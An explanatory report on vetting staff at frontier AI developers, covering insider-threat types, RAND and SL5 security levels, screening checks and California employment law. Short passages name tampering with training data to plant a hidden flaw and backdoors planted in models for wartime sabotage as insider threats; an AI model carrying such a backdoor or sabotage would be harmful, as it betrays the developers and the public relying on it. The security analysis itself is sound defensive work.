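# Personnel vetting and security clearances for staff of frontier AI developers

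## What personnel vetting protects at an AI company

Personnel vetting is the checks an organisation makes, before and after hiring, to decide whether it can trust a person with access to something valuable or dangerous. Governments vet the people who handle state secrets. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now have to decide how far to vet their own staff. As private employers, they have fewer records to consult and fewer legal powers than a government.

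Personnel vetting is meant to reduce insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, by choice or under pressure. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier developers, and found general agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk. For a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who consistently put recruiting, pressuring and tricking people above other categories of threat. Both findings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents at AI companies.

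### What an insider could take or damage

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and avoids the cost of training, which is most of a model's expense. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing about 750 words with a finished model costs less than half a cent.

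Vetting also protects research methods. A thief who steals a weight file gets one model, but a better training technique can improve every model the thief builds afterward, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Weights run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing the copying, but a method may fit into a few lines of code, a photograph of a whiteboard or an overheard conversation. A hidden microphone can therefore be a serious matter at an AI company. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors accuse an OpenAI employee of planting one.

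An unreleased model can lose value even if no one steals its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a cross-industry non-profit called the SL5 Task Force, counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival can train an imitation on them. It also counts the model's inputs, because someone who tampers with training data can plant a hidden flaw in the model.

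Vetting also protects the security systems themselves. An administrator may hold encryption keys or control the settings that keep a sensitive network separate from the internet, and RAND describes operations in which outsiders manipulate staff into connecting a network that had been isolated. An insider with this kind of access can do harm without stealing anything. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and points out that a backdoor planted for use in wartime would not harm the company in peacetime. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public interest requires.

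### From background check to removal of access

Three terms recur in this subject, and people often confuse them.

A *background check* is an employer's own review of an applicant's identity, work history, criminal record and similar facts. The employer usually buys it from a screening firm, and it covers the applicant's past up to the date of the check.

A *security clearance* is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Only a government agency or a cleared company can request one on a person's behalf, which is called sponsorship. A company needs its own facility clearance before its staff can obtain theirs. After the request, investigators examine the person's life, and officials weigh the findings against written guidelines, which is called adjudication.

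*Continuous vetting* means automated, repeated record checks on people who already have approval. These checks can reveal a new arrest, for example, before the next full review. Continuous vetting differs from monitoring what employees do on company computers, although a security team may use both.

A security clearance covers access to classified information, but a developer's model weights are ordinarily trade secrets. A clearance therefore gives nobody a right to see the weights, and a company may give access to people without one. Some companies may also adopt private schemes that use the word "clearance". Thiergart and colleagues, for example, use it for the highest of their five sensitivity levels, which involves no government decision.

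All three fit into one sequence, which the Task Force's draft follows in outline:

1. **Sort jobs by access.** The company works out what each post can reach and sets the depth of the check to match.
2. **Check the applicant.** Every applicant goes through a background check. For a clearance, government investigators do a deeper inquiry.
3. **Decide.** Company officials judge the results of a company check, and government adjudicators decide on a clearance.
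4. **Grant access.** The employee signs agreements on secrecy and, in sensitive posts, on reporting foreign contacts or travel, and then receives the access that the post needs.
5. **Keep checking.** Continuous vetting, fresh screening at intervals and monitoring of computer use all belong here.
6. **Remove access.** This happens when a person leaves or changes jobs, and also when warning signs appear.

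The order is not rigid. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if other safeguards compensate for the unfinished check. A company that cannot wait for the full inquiry gets its new engineer sooner but carries the risk in the meantime. The last step also has a limit, because a researcher who hands back a badge and laptop still knows how the training runs work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a separate route by which methods can leak.

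### Four kinds of insider

How much any of these steps can achieve depends on how the person became an insider threat. Most documented cases come from governments and armed forces, so they show what spies have done there but provide little evidence of how often spying happens at AI companies.

**The placed insider** works for an outside power before applying. A capable state can train people years in advance and help them become strong candidates. It doesn't need to know which company it will target, because many organisations select on similar criteria, as RAND observes. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, and Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who gave the Soviet Union weapons research. The check on the applicant matters most here because it is the only one made before the person has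 any access. It could expose a false identity, an invented job or an undisclosed tie to a foreign government, but it would find little against a candidate with a genuine degree and a clean record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such people difficult to detect and call cleared staff a more direct but still imperfect defence.

**The recruited insider** joins honestly and later starts working for an outside party. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors for sending military information to China in exchange for bribes. Recruiters are often less direct. RAND notes that they can hide who they are and what they want, and can present a payment as a fee for trying out a product. Because the relationship has not begun at hiring, a check at that stage can at most find a weakness, such as heavy debt, that a recruiter might later use. Employers have a better chance of detecting recruitment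 after hire, by noticing unexplained money, unreported foreign contacts or odd patterns of access.

**A coerced insider** may be loyal. RAND cites allegations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families. Blackmailers also create leverage by persuading someone to copy one harmless-looking file, then threatening to report it. An applicant check might reveal that a person has relatives within reach of a hostile government, which makes the person more exposed to coercion but isn't evidence of disloyalty. After hiring, the best source of warning is usually the employee, so Nevo proposes clear protocols for AI company staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats. But an employee who expects to lose access or a job after reporting a threat has good reason to keep quiet.

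**An insider with a grievance or a strong belief** can act without any outside power. One employee may want revenge after a dispute, while another may believe the public should see what the company is building. A skilled recruiter can exploit either. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade. RAND describes a similar case at an AI company, in which an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast hears a story about how a leak would slow it down. Ongoing checks are the most likely to help, and the useful signs may be in personnel files rather than public records. The US government's security control catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, refers to compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes, though many disgruntled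 people never steal anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include protected channels for whistleblowers among the basic measures, and these give a worried employee an alternative to leaking.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits rather than bad intent. Training and well-designed systems address these problems better than vetting does.

### Five security levels, and the people they still depend on

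How deep vetting should go depends on the attacker a company wants to stop. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strength of the operation it should defeat. RAND designed the scale to protect model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to research methods. The levels are cumulative, and the last column of the table below gives examples of the personnel measures that the two reports introduce at each level.

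| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Personnel measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Exit procedures, whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer resources but real access | Screening of new hires, an insider-threat programme |
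| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work on protected methods |

Level 2 does not account for insiders, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks for a company that stops there. RAND's experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top two, so the higher levels are less certain. Their views ranged from believing that level 3 measures would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

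Many of the measures in the five levels are technical and can reduce the number of people able to do serious harm. Staff can work with weights through software that makes copying hard, and hardware can limit how fast data leaves the building. RAND's experts disagreed about how small the group should be. Some insisted on cutting access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

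Even a very small group includes someone who holds the keys and repairs the system when it fails. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that two people approve every critical operation on the most sensitive models, partly because they doubt that private vetting can reliably identify a sophisticated adversary. This protects the company against one bad actor but not against two working together, and they would still require at least one of the two approvers to come from the most closely vetted tier.

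Protecting research methods depends even more on trusting employees. A company can divide its work into compartments so that a planted employee learns only one part, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Limits on data transfer also can't stop people from taking what they remember.

### Months or years

The SL5 Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It is planning mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose models other states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage. Vetting may not fit that schedule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list personnel security, along with secure buildings and supply chains, among the measures that organisations are unlikely to be able to set up quickly. Nevo thinks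 screening AI staff properly may require changes to employment law, and judged that protection against hostile states in general was years away.

A company can still take some steps in the sequence on its own. Within the law, it can sort its jobs, order background checks and cut off access. But a clearance requires a sponsor, a facility clearance and a place in a government queue, and new legal powers require a legislature. The practical question for frontier developers is therefore which steps take months, which take years, and whether money, law, the supply of investigators or the company's own willingness to begin sets the pace of each.

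## How companies sort jobs and check applicants

A developer can start vetting on its own authority, and it sorts jobs before it checks people. Deep checks take time and intrude on private life, so a company has reason to reserve them for posts whose holders could do the most damage. US government agencies also base the level of vetting on how much harm a post's holder could do, which they estimate from the post's risk and sensitivity, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. In the United Kingdom, the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), a government guide for industry, puts an assessment of insider threats before the screening of individuals.

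### Ranking jobs by the harm they allow

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) adapts this method to AI companies. It gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on whether the job can reach security-critical systems or "covered models", which are models the company has judged capable enough to need the strongest protection. The levels range from SenL-1 for jobs with ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for weight custodians, who handle the weights themselves within separate compartments. The company reviews each level once a year and whenever a job's duties change significantly. Engineers at outside suppliers also get a level, since a contractor with administrator access can do as much harm as an employee.

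Checks and duties both grow with the level:

| Level | Checks on the applicant | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" disclosure packet | Secrecy agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same packet | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The packet, plus interviews with the applicant and references | Also acknowledges the two-person approval rule and gives notice of travel |
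| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also follows special procedures for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The duties help a company even when it can't prove that anyone is spying. If a SenL-3 engineer has agreed to report foreign contacts and the security team later learns of one the engineer didn't report, the company can act on that breach alone.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on a separate SenL Framework Document from November 2025 for the exact boundaries between levels, the criteria for judging what a check turns up and how to handle borderline jobs. The draft alone therefore gives a company the outline of a scheme but not enough detail to assign a level to, for example, a researcher who trains small models and occasionally needs a large one.

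The ranking reserves SenL-5, the strictest level, for custodians, but the draft's building rules increase the number of staff who need it. All equipment on the protected network, including the devices staff log in from, must be inside hardened areas called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-4 researcher who works on that network needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company must log everything the researcher does there. A developer with several hundred such researchers would have to raise most of them to SenL-5 or employ many escorts.

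Jobs are harder to rank by access to research methods than by access to model weights because, as RAND points out, the methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Ranking jobs by access is also of little use if most staff can reach the same material. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described such a situation in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and anyone who could open it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

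The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Internal AI tools can also help employees find sensitive information. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a microphone also used a staff AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charge. An employee's real access includes whatever the company's search tools and assistants will retrieve on request, and a ranking based on job titles would leave out that access.

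### What the applicant discloses

Under the March draft, everyone fills in a Private SF-86, whatever their level. The original SF-86 is the long questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance complete, covering residence, work, foreign contacts, finances and conduct. The private version asks for similarly comprehensive disclosure, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

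The checker uses the past addresses on the form to decide which courts to search, and the work history to decide whom to call. The form also commits the applicant to one account of their past. A job at a foreign state laboratory may be harmless, but leaving it off the form gives the company a reason to doubt the rest of the applicant's answers.

The government has better tools than companies at this stage. Before an investigator starts work, agencies review the questionnaire, verify identity and citizenship, pull credit records and search federal financial and law-enforcement databases, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. Some applicants also give fingerprints, which the government uses to confirm identity and find criminal records. A company has no general right to search the federal databases. If it finds that an applicant lied, it can usually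 do little more than withdraw the offer.

For SenL-4 and SenL-5, Thiergart and colleagues add "verified" interviews with the applicant and with references, to assess character and reliability. Unlike a form, an interviewer can follow up on an evasive answer about a gap between jobs or an unexplained source of money. Verification matters because a dishonest applicant can have a friend pose as a former manager. A careful interviewer gets the manager's number from the employer, not the applicant.

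The company must also protect the packets themselves, because a foreign recruiter could use details of employees' debts, relatives abroad and past misconduct to choose whom to approach. A company that collects packets from all its staff, including those with no access to anything sensitive, takes on this risk for a modest gain at the lowest levels.

### What each check can find, and what it costs

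A full private check combines seven kinds of inquiry. The times below are rough estimates for an applicant who has lived mostly in the United States.

| Check | What the checker does | Usual time | Weakness against a capable spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Matches an identity document to the person presenting it | Minutes to a day | A hostile state can issue genuine documents |
| Employment and education | Confirms jobs and degrees with the employer or university | Several days | The spy may have earned them |
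| Criminal record | Searches court records under known names and addresses | One day to two weeks | Many spies have no record |
| Sanctions lists | Compares name and birth date with government lists | Minutes, plus time to rule out false matches | Undisclosed affiliations do not appear |
| Finances | Reviews debts and bankruptcies in a credit report | Minutes | Hidden income rarely appears |
| References | Interviews people who know the applicant | One to three weeks | Applicants usually choose their own references |
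| Foreign ties | Searches publications, patents, company registers and social media | Hours to days | A secret relationship leaves little public trace |

Record checks work best for people whose records are all in one country. Even a US criminal search may involve several county courts, and at some of them a clerk must look up the file. If an applicant studied in one country and worked in two others, the checker has to deal with different languages and record systems, and some authorities will not answer a foreign company. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and overseas offices as an open question.

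Checking an applicant's foreign ties takes the most judgement. An analyst can find out who paid for the applicant's doctorate, which laboratories they have published with and whether they hold a stake in a foreign company. Most such ties are ordinary, because AI researchers often study abroad and publish with colleagues in other countries. The analyst therefore needs to know enough about AI research to recognise an unusual arrangement, such as a second salaried post that the applicant never mentioned. Even then, the analyst should ask the applicant about it, because there may be an innocent explanation.

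The cost of checking an applicant depends mainly on how much of the work a person has to do. Screening firms can largely automate identity, sanctions and credit checks, and an ordinary package that adds criminal records and past employment typically costs between tens of dollars and a few hundred. Interviews cost more. If an investigator speaks to the applicant and four references, and needs three hours to arrange, hold and write up each conversation, that makes 15 hours of work, or $1,500 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. This is only a rough indication of scale, because Thiergart and colleagues give no price or timetable for their scheme.

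Even several times that sum would be small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model. Delay is likely to matter more. A researcher with three job offers may not wait three weeks for one company to finish its interviews, and the hiring manager will press for an exception.

### Applicants under false identities

Some people apply to AI companies under false identities. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US securities regulators on November 2, ahead of its stock-market listing. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quoted Anthropic as stating in the filing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, whereas many of the risks companies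 list in such filings have never happened to them. The statement doesn't specify how many such people applied, who sent them or whether any of them got a job.

How a company can catch such an applicant depends on the kind of false identity. If the person is invented, ordinary employment, education and credit checks can expose the false history, provided that the checker finds the contact details independently. For example, the university might have no record of the degree, the supposed employer might be reachable only through a number the applicant supplied, and a credit history that should go back 15 years might begin last spring.

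A stolen identity is more dangerous than an invented one because the records behind it are real. A background check correctly finds a degree, a work history and no criminal convictions, but the records belong to someone other than the applicant. More searches of the same kind only add to the company's false confidence.

The company can catch this applicant only by connecting the records to the person who turns up for work. It can examine an original identity document in person and compare the photograph with the applicant's face. It can call a former manager through the former employer's main number and ask them to describe the person or recognise a picture. It can check that the person who starts the job is the one who sat the interviews, because a skilled accomplice may have taken them. Remote hiring makes each of these checks easier to evade, since an applicant can alter a video image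 or have someone off camera supply the answers.

Warning signs may also appear after an offer. The new employee may ask the company to send a laptop to an address that doesn't match the application, ask for wages to be paid into an account in another name, or connect from an unexpected country. Each has innocent explanations, such as a recent move, but two or three together justify withholding access until the person comes into an office.

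Sometimes the real owner of an identity cooperates, perhaps for a share of the salary. That person can pass the document check and then hand the job to someone else. The employer is likely to notice the switch only if it repeatedly compares the worker with the person it checked after hire, or if the worker is regularly in an office with colleagues.

### Early access and repeated screening

Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access, which can spare a new employee some of the wait because the quick checks can finish well before the interviews. They leave the compensating safeguards to the SenL Framework Document. Walsh and colleagues describe a comparable practice in the US government. Some agencies let a person start work or hold an interim clearance after reviewing the questionnaire and running the first database checks, while the full investigation continues. The agencies can withdraw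 that permission at any time.

A developer could similarly confirm a new engineer's identity, recent employment and sanctions status before their first day. The engineer could then work with public code and ordinary office systems until the interviews were complete. This preserves the benefit of the slower checks only if the company withholds sensitive access until they are finished. A team under deadline pressure will be tempted to grant access early, so someone outside the team should make that decision.

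Checks also go out of date, so under the March draft the company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months, with shorter intervals at higher levels. It also rescreens people when they move to a higher-level job or when monitoring turns up a triggering event. For every 100 employees, the 18-month cycle produces about 67 screenings a year and the 13-month cycle about 92. That difference is small considering how much more damage a weight custodian can do than someone at SenL-1. At a company where most staff have little sensitive access, most repeat screenings would be of the people who pose the least risk.

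By comparison, the federal government asks its vetted staff for a new questionnaire every five years, or about 20 questionnaires a year for every 100 people. It can wait longer because automated checks of government databases run in between. A private company has fewer automated checks to rely on, so it has to ask more often.

The Task Force has since changed its approach to screening. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates an update to June 4, 2026. A later wording of the rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, omits the Private SF-86 and the interviews and describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research. It says a company can either partner with the government, which would use its own powers to investigate and decide, or adopt the SenL scheme alone. The Task Force considers the government path stronger,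 though it may depend on new legal authority. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways for agencies to work with AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

The later wording also requires people who enter Weight Enclaves unescorted to be vetted in proportion to their access. Weight Enclaves are the more tightly isolated parts of the protected network, where systems work directly with the covered models. Fewer people need to enter them than the Red Zones as a whole, so a company that based its vetting on the enclaves would have fewer staff to put through the deepest checks. The missing detail may have moved to the SenL Framework Document, but a developer that wrote its procedures from the March text would be relying on rules that the Task Force is still revising.

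### What developers promise and what they are known to do

Public commitments on vetting are general. The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the European Commission's Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow voluntarily to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its security provisions cover insider threats and background checks. The chapter applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the experts who led the drafting assumed would be only about 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory commits to write a safety and security framework, put it into effect, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it.

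Signatories to the Code accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, but they should also fit their efforts to the size of the risk, and the Code allows other methods that achieve equal or better security. A developer might therefore argue that tight technical controls justify lighter checks on some staff. The lead drafters also considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

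The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, does not include background checks in the measures against insiders that it recommends in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. The brief lists five: limiting access and requiring several people for critical actions, keeping records of permissions up to date, monitoring behaviour for anomalies, labelling sensitive data and training staff. The Forum based the brief on its member firms' published material and on talks with their security experts, and intended it to describe a baseline. The omission suggests that the firms had not made applicant screening part of their shared public advice. They may still screen applicants, because a short first brief leaves out much that companies do.

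According to Constantin, Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI told reporters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In these statements, neither company said which checks applicants go through, how far back the checks reach or how many people fail them.

Most of the evidence about what companies do concerns their buildings and recruitment. Constantin relays *Financial Times* reporting that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated private meeting rooms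 from public ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper attributed its account to a person familiar with each company's plans, so some details rest on a single unnamed source.

These measures cost money and inconvenience staff, so they are better evidence of effort than a general statement. They mostly control where people can go and who monitors them after they are hired. A former FBI agent may well tighten hiring too, but the appointment alone doesn't show whether a company interviews an applicant's references or examines their foreign ties.

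Competition affects how much vetting a company is willing to do. According to the people who spoke about OpenAI's practices, some staff who took security concerns to its leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security, and AsiaOne reports that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. Their work can limit what an untrustworthy employee is able to reach, but hiring decisions still depend on the checks that the company chooses to run and the law allows.

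## What the law lets a private employer ask

US law lets a frontier developer ask applicants most of the questions that matter for counterintelligence, including where they have lived, who has paid them and whether they hold a second job. It puts tighter limits on how the company checks the answers. Federal and California statutes control when a company may look at a criminal record, what it must tell applicants before it pays someone to investigate them, and which methods it may not use. California's rules matter most because, according to Just Security, most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Separate rules on citizenship and national origin affect how a company words its questions and uses the answers.

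### Buying a report from a screening firm

The main federal statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers much more than credit. The U.S. Code defines a "consumer report" to include any communication from a reporting agency about a person's character, reputation or way of life that an employer will use to judge them for a job. A reporting agency is a business that regularly gathers such information for a fee and passes it to others. Screening firms and private intelligence firms that sell reports on applicants' foreign ties both fit that definition.

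The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, sets out the steps in a guide for employers. Before ordering a report, the company gives the applicant a written notice, separate from the application form, and gets written permission. Before refusing an applicant because of anything in the report, the company must give them a copy and a summary of their rights, so that they can point out mistakes. After a refusal, it sends another notice, which names the agency that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it. Permission can cover a person's whole employment if the notice makes that clear, which helps a company that rescreens its staff every year or two.

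The section of the U.S. Code on permissible purposes of consumer reports contains a national security exception that only federal agencies can use, however sensitive a job at a private developer may be. It lets an agency head delay giving someone their report by finding in writing that disclosure would, for example, compromise classified information or seriously jeopardise an investigation.

When an employer suspects a current employee of misconduct at work, an outside investigator can report on it without the usual notice and consent. If the employer then disciplines the employee, it must give them a summary of the findings but can withhold the investigator's sources. FTC staff think this exception does not cover job applicants. They reasoned that Congress wanted to let employers investigate misconduct without alerting the suspect, a purpose that doesn't apply to routine screening of applicants.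 The staff view doesn't bind the courts, but a developer would be taking a legal risk each time it relied on the exception to screen an applicant without the usual notice and consent.

California also has its own law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). Under federal law, a report is "investigative" only if it is based on interviews with people who know the applicant. California's definition, as published by FindLaw, covers information on character or reputation obtained "through any means", so an ordinary search of court records can make a report investigative.

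Section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires the company to tell the applicant who will investigate them, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and get their written consent. The form must include a box the applicant can tick to receive a copy of the report, which the company must send within three business days of receiving it. The applicant can have this copy even if the company intends to hire them, whereas federal law requires one only before an adverse decision such as a refusal. A company that breaks these rules can owe the applicant their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, but the minimum does not apply in class actions.

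ICRAA also generally bars a screening firm from reporting convictions more than seven years old, counted from the end of the case or the person's release. Section 1786.18 of the California Civil Code makes an exception for an employer whose regulator explicitly requires it to check for those older convictions. A developer that screens people on its own initiative cannot use that exception.

### Criminal records and credit

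California's Fair Chance Act requires an employer to make a conditional job offer before it asks about convictions or searches for them. The Act took effect in January 2018 and generally applies to employers with five or more employees, according to Karitani's *Reminders About California's Fair Chance Act*. Some records stay off limits even after the offer. The California Civil Rights Department's *Know Your Rights* page lists arrests that did not lead to a conviction, sealed or expunged convictions, and diversion programmes, which let a defendant avoid a conviction by meeting conditions such as treatment.

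Even a conviction that the company may consider doesn't automatically justify withdrawing the offer. Under the bill text published by LegiScan, the company must weigh at least the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed and the nature of the job. The California Civil Rights Department's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023) states the test as whether the conviction has "a direct and adverse relationship" with the job's specific duties. The law firm LCW, in *California Modifies Regulation for Considering Criminal History in Employment Decisions* (2023), dates the revised regulation to October 1, 2023. For someone who will handle model weights, a recent conviction for breaking into an employer's computers would probably meet the test, but an old conviction for drunk driving probably would not.

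The company must then tell the applicant about its preliminary decision and allow at least five business days for a reply. If the applicant disputes the record and is gathering evidence, they get five more. These protections affect many people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 809 (2023) estimated that about one in five Californians has a criminal record of some kind. The protections do little to weaken a developer's defenses against spies, because many spies have no criminal record.

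The law does, however, prevent a company from copying the government's SF-86 questionnaire word for word. The SF-86 includes questions about arrests, illegal drug use and some mental-health history. California restricts questions about arrests and past cannabis use, and federal disability law generally bars medical questions until the company has made an offer. A "Private SF-86" like the one in the SL5 Task Force's March draft would therefore need to omit some questions and postpone others.

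California also bars most employers from using credit reports to choose staff, except for eight kinds of job (Labor Code section 1024.5, in force since January 2012). One exception covers jobs with access to trade secrets that the employer makes reasonable efforts to protect. Model weights closely fit that description of a trade secret, so a developer could order a credit report on an employee who looks after them, but usually not on a receptionist. The company must first notify the person in writing and name the exception it is using (Civil Code section 1785.20.5).

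The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* cites a 2018 California Supreme Court ruling, *Connor v. First Student*, that an employer may have to comply with both the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) and the state's credit-reporting law for the same background report.

### Lie detectors, private accounts and politics

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act, in force since December 1988, bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant take a lie-detector test, even if the applicant is willing. The Act also covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices used to judge someone's honesty. It would probably cover software that scores truthfulness from a video interview.

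Government employers are exempt from the federal restrictions on lie-detector tests. Federal agencies may also test the staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors, so a government examiner might be able to test some employees of a developer with such a contract, but the contract would not let the developer run its own tests on applicants. Narrower exemptions cover some security-guard firms and some companies that make or distribute controlled drugs.

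A private employer can ask a current employee to take a polygraph while it investigates a specific loss, and the statute's examples include industrial espionage and sabotage. The employee must have had access to the property at issue, and the company must set out in writing why it reasonably suspects them. The employee can refuse, and the company cannot dismiss them over the refusal or the result without other supporting evidence. A developer that finds its weights have been copied could therefore ask a suspected employee to take a polygraph, but it cannot test all its engineers every year to screen for spies.

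Employers also have largely no right to see private accounts. Since January 2013, section 980 of California's Labor Code has barred employers from asking applicants to share social-media passwords, log in while someone watches, or hand over private posts. The section's definition of social media includes email and text messages. An employer may ask an employee for personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. It may also read public posts, but if it pays an outside firm to read them, the firm's findings become a report with all the duties described above.

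California's protection of political activity could make it harder for developers to screen out people who might leak or sabotage out of conviction. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code bar employers from controlling employees' political activities or affiliations, and section 98.6 extends this protection to applicants. California courts read "political activity" broadly, so a developer would take a legal risk by rejecting an engineer for joining a campaign to halt AI development. It can still require confidentiality and dismiss anyone who breaches it. Section 98.6 also protects some lawful conduct outside work, although courts have read that part narrowly.

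Since January 2024, California has also barred most employers from penalising off-duty cannabis use or asking applicants about past use. Slides from the state's civil rights agency, published by the law firm Fisher Phillips, list an exception for positions that involve a federal background investigation or security clearance. The exception would not cover positions at a company's own top sensitivity level, even if the company called that level a clearance.

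Developers may want to use their own AI models for some of this work, and California has two sets of rules on automated hiring decisions. Regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply the state's anti-discrimination law to software that screens or ranks applicants and require employers to keep the related records for four years. State privacy regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026 add duties that businesses must meet by January 1, 2027. If software replaces or largely replaces human judgement in a hiring decision, the company will have to tell the applicant beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

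A company can avoid the privacy duties by having a person make the decision, but that person must understand the software's output, consider other information and have the authority to overrule the software. Good vetting also calls for this kind of human review. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that does most US clearance investigations, argues in C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) that automated tools should help human analysts "assess context and intent".

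### Do these rules defeat counterintelligence checks?

Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which works with companies and universities to counter economic espionage. Lyons (2026) argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that California's ICRAA prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because it requires disclosure, consent and a copy of the report. He wrote that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

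The concern has some merit. An intelligence service could send several applicants to the same company, have each request a copy, and compare the copies to learn which fake employers the investigators had spotted and which they had accepted. This information is much less useful to an honest applicant than to a service planning its next attempt.

ICRAA does, however, protect people who talk to investigators. An applicant may inspect the screening firm's file, but section 1786.10 of the California Civil Code lets the firm withhold most of its sources unless the applicant sues and obtains them through the court. This exception does not cover public records or databases for sale. A former colleague who raises a concern can therefore usually stay anonymous, although the applicant may guess who it was from the details.

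Many of the duties also depend on who runs the check. A company's own employees are not a reporting agency, because they do not sell reports to others. The table compares in-house checks with agency checks for an applicant in California.

| Rule | Report bought from an outside firm | Check by the company's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Separate notice and written consent | Required by federal and state law | Not required by the FCRA or ICRAA |
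| Description of the investigation's scope | Required by ICRAA | Not required by ICRAA |
| Copy for the applicant | On request, within three business days | Certain public records only, within seven days |
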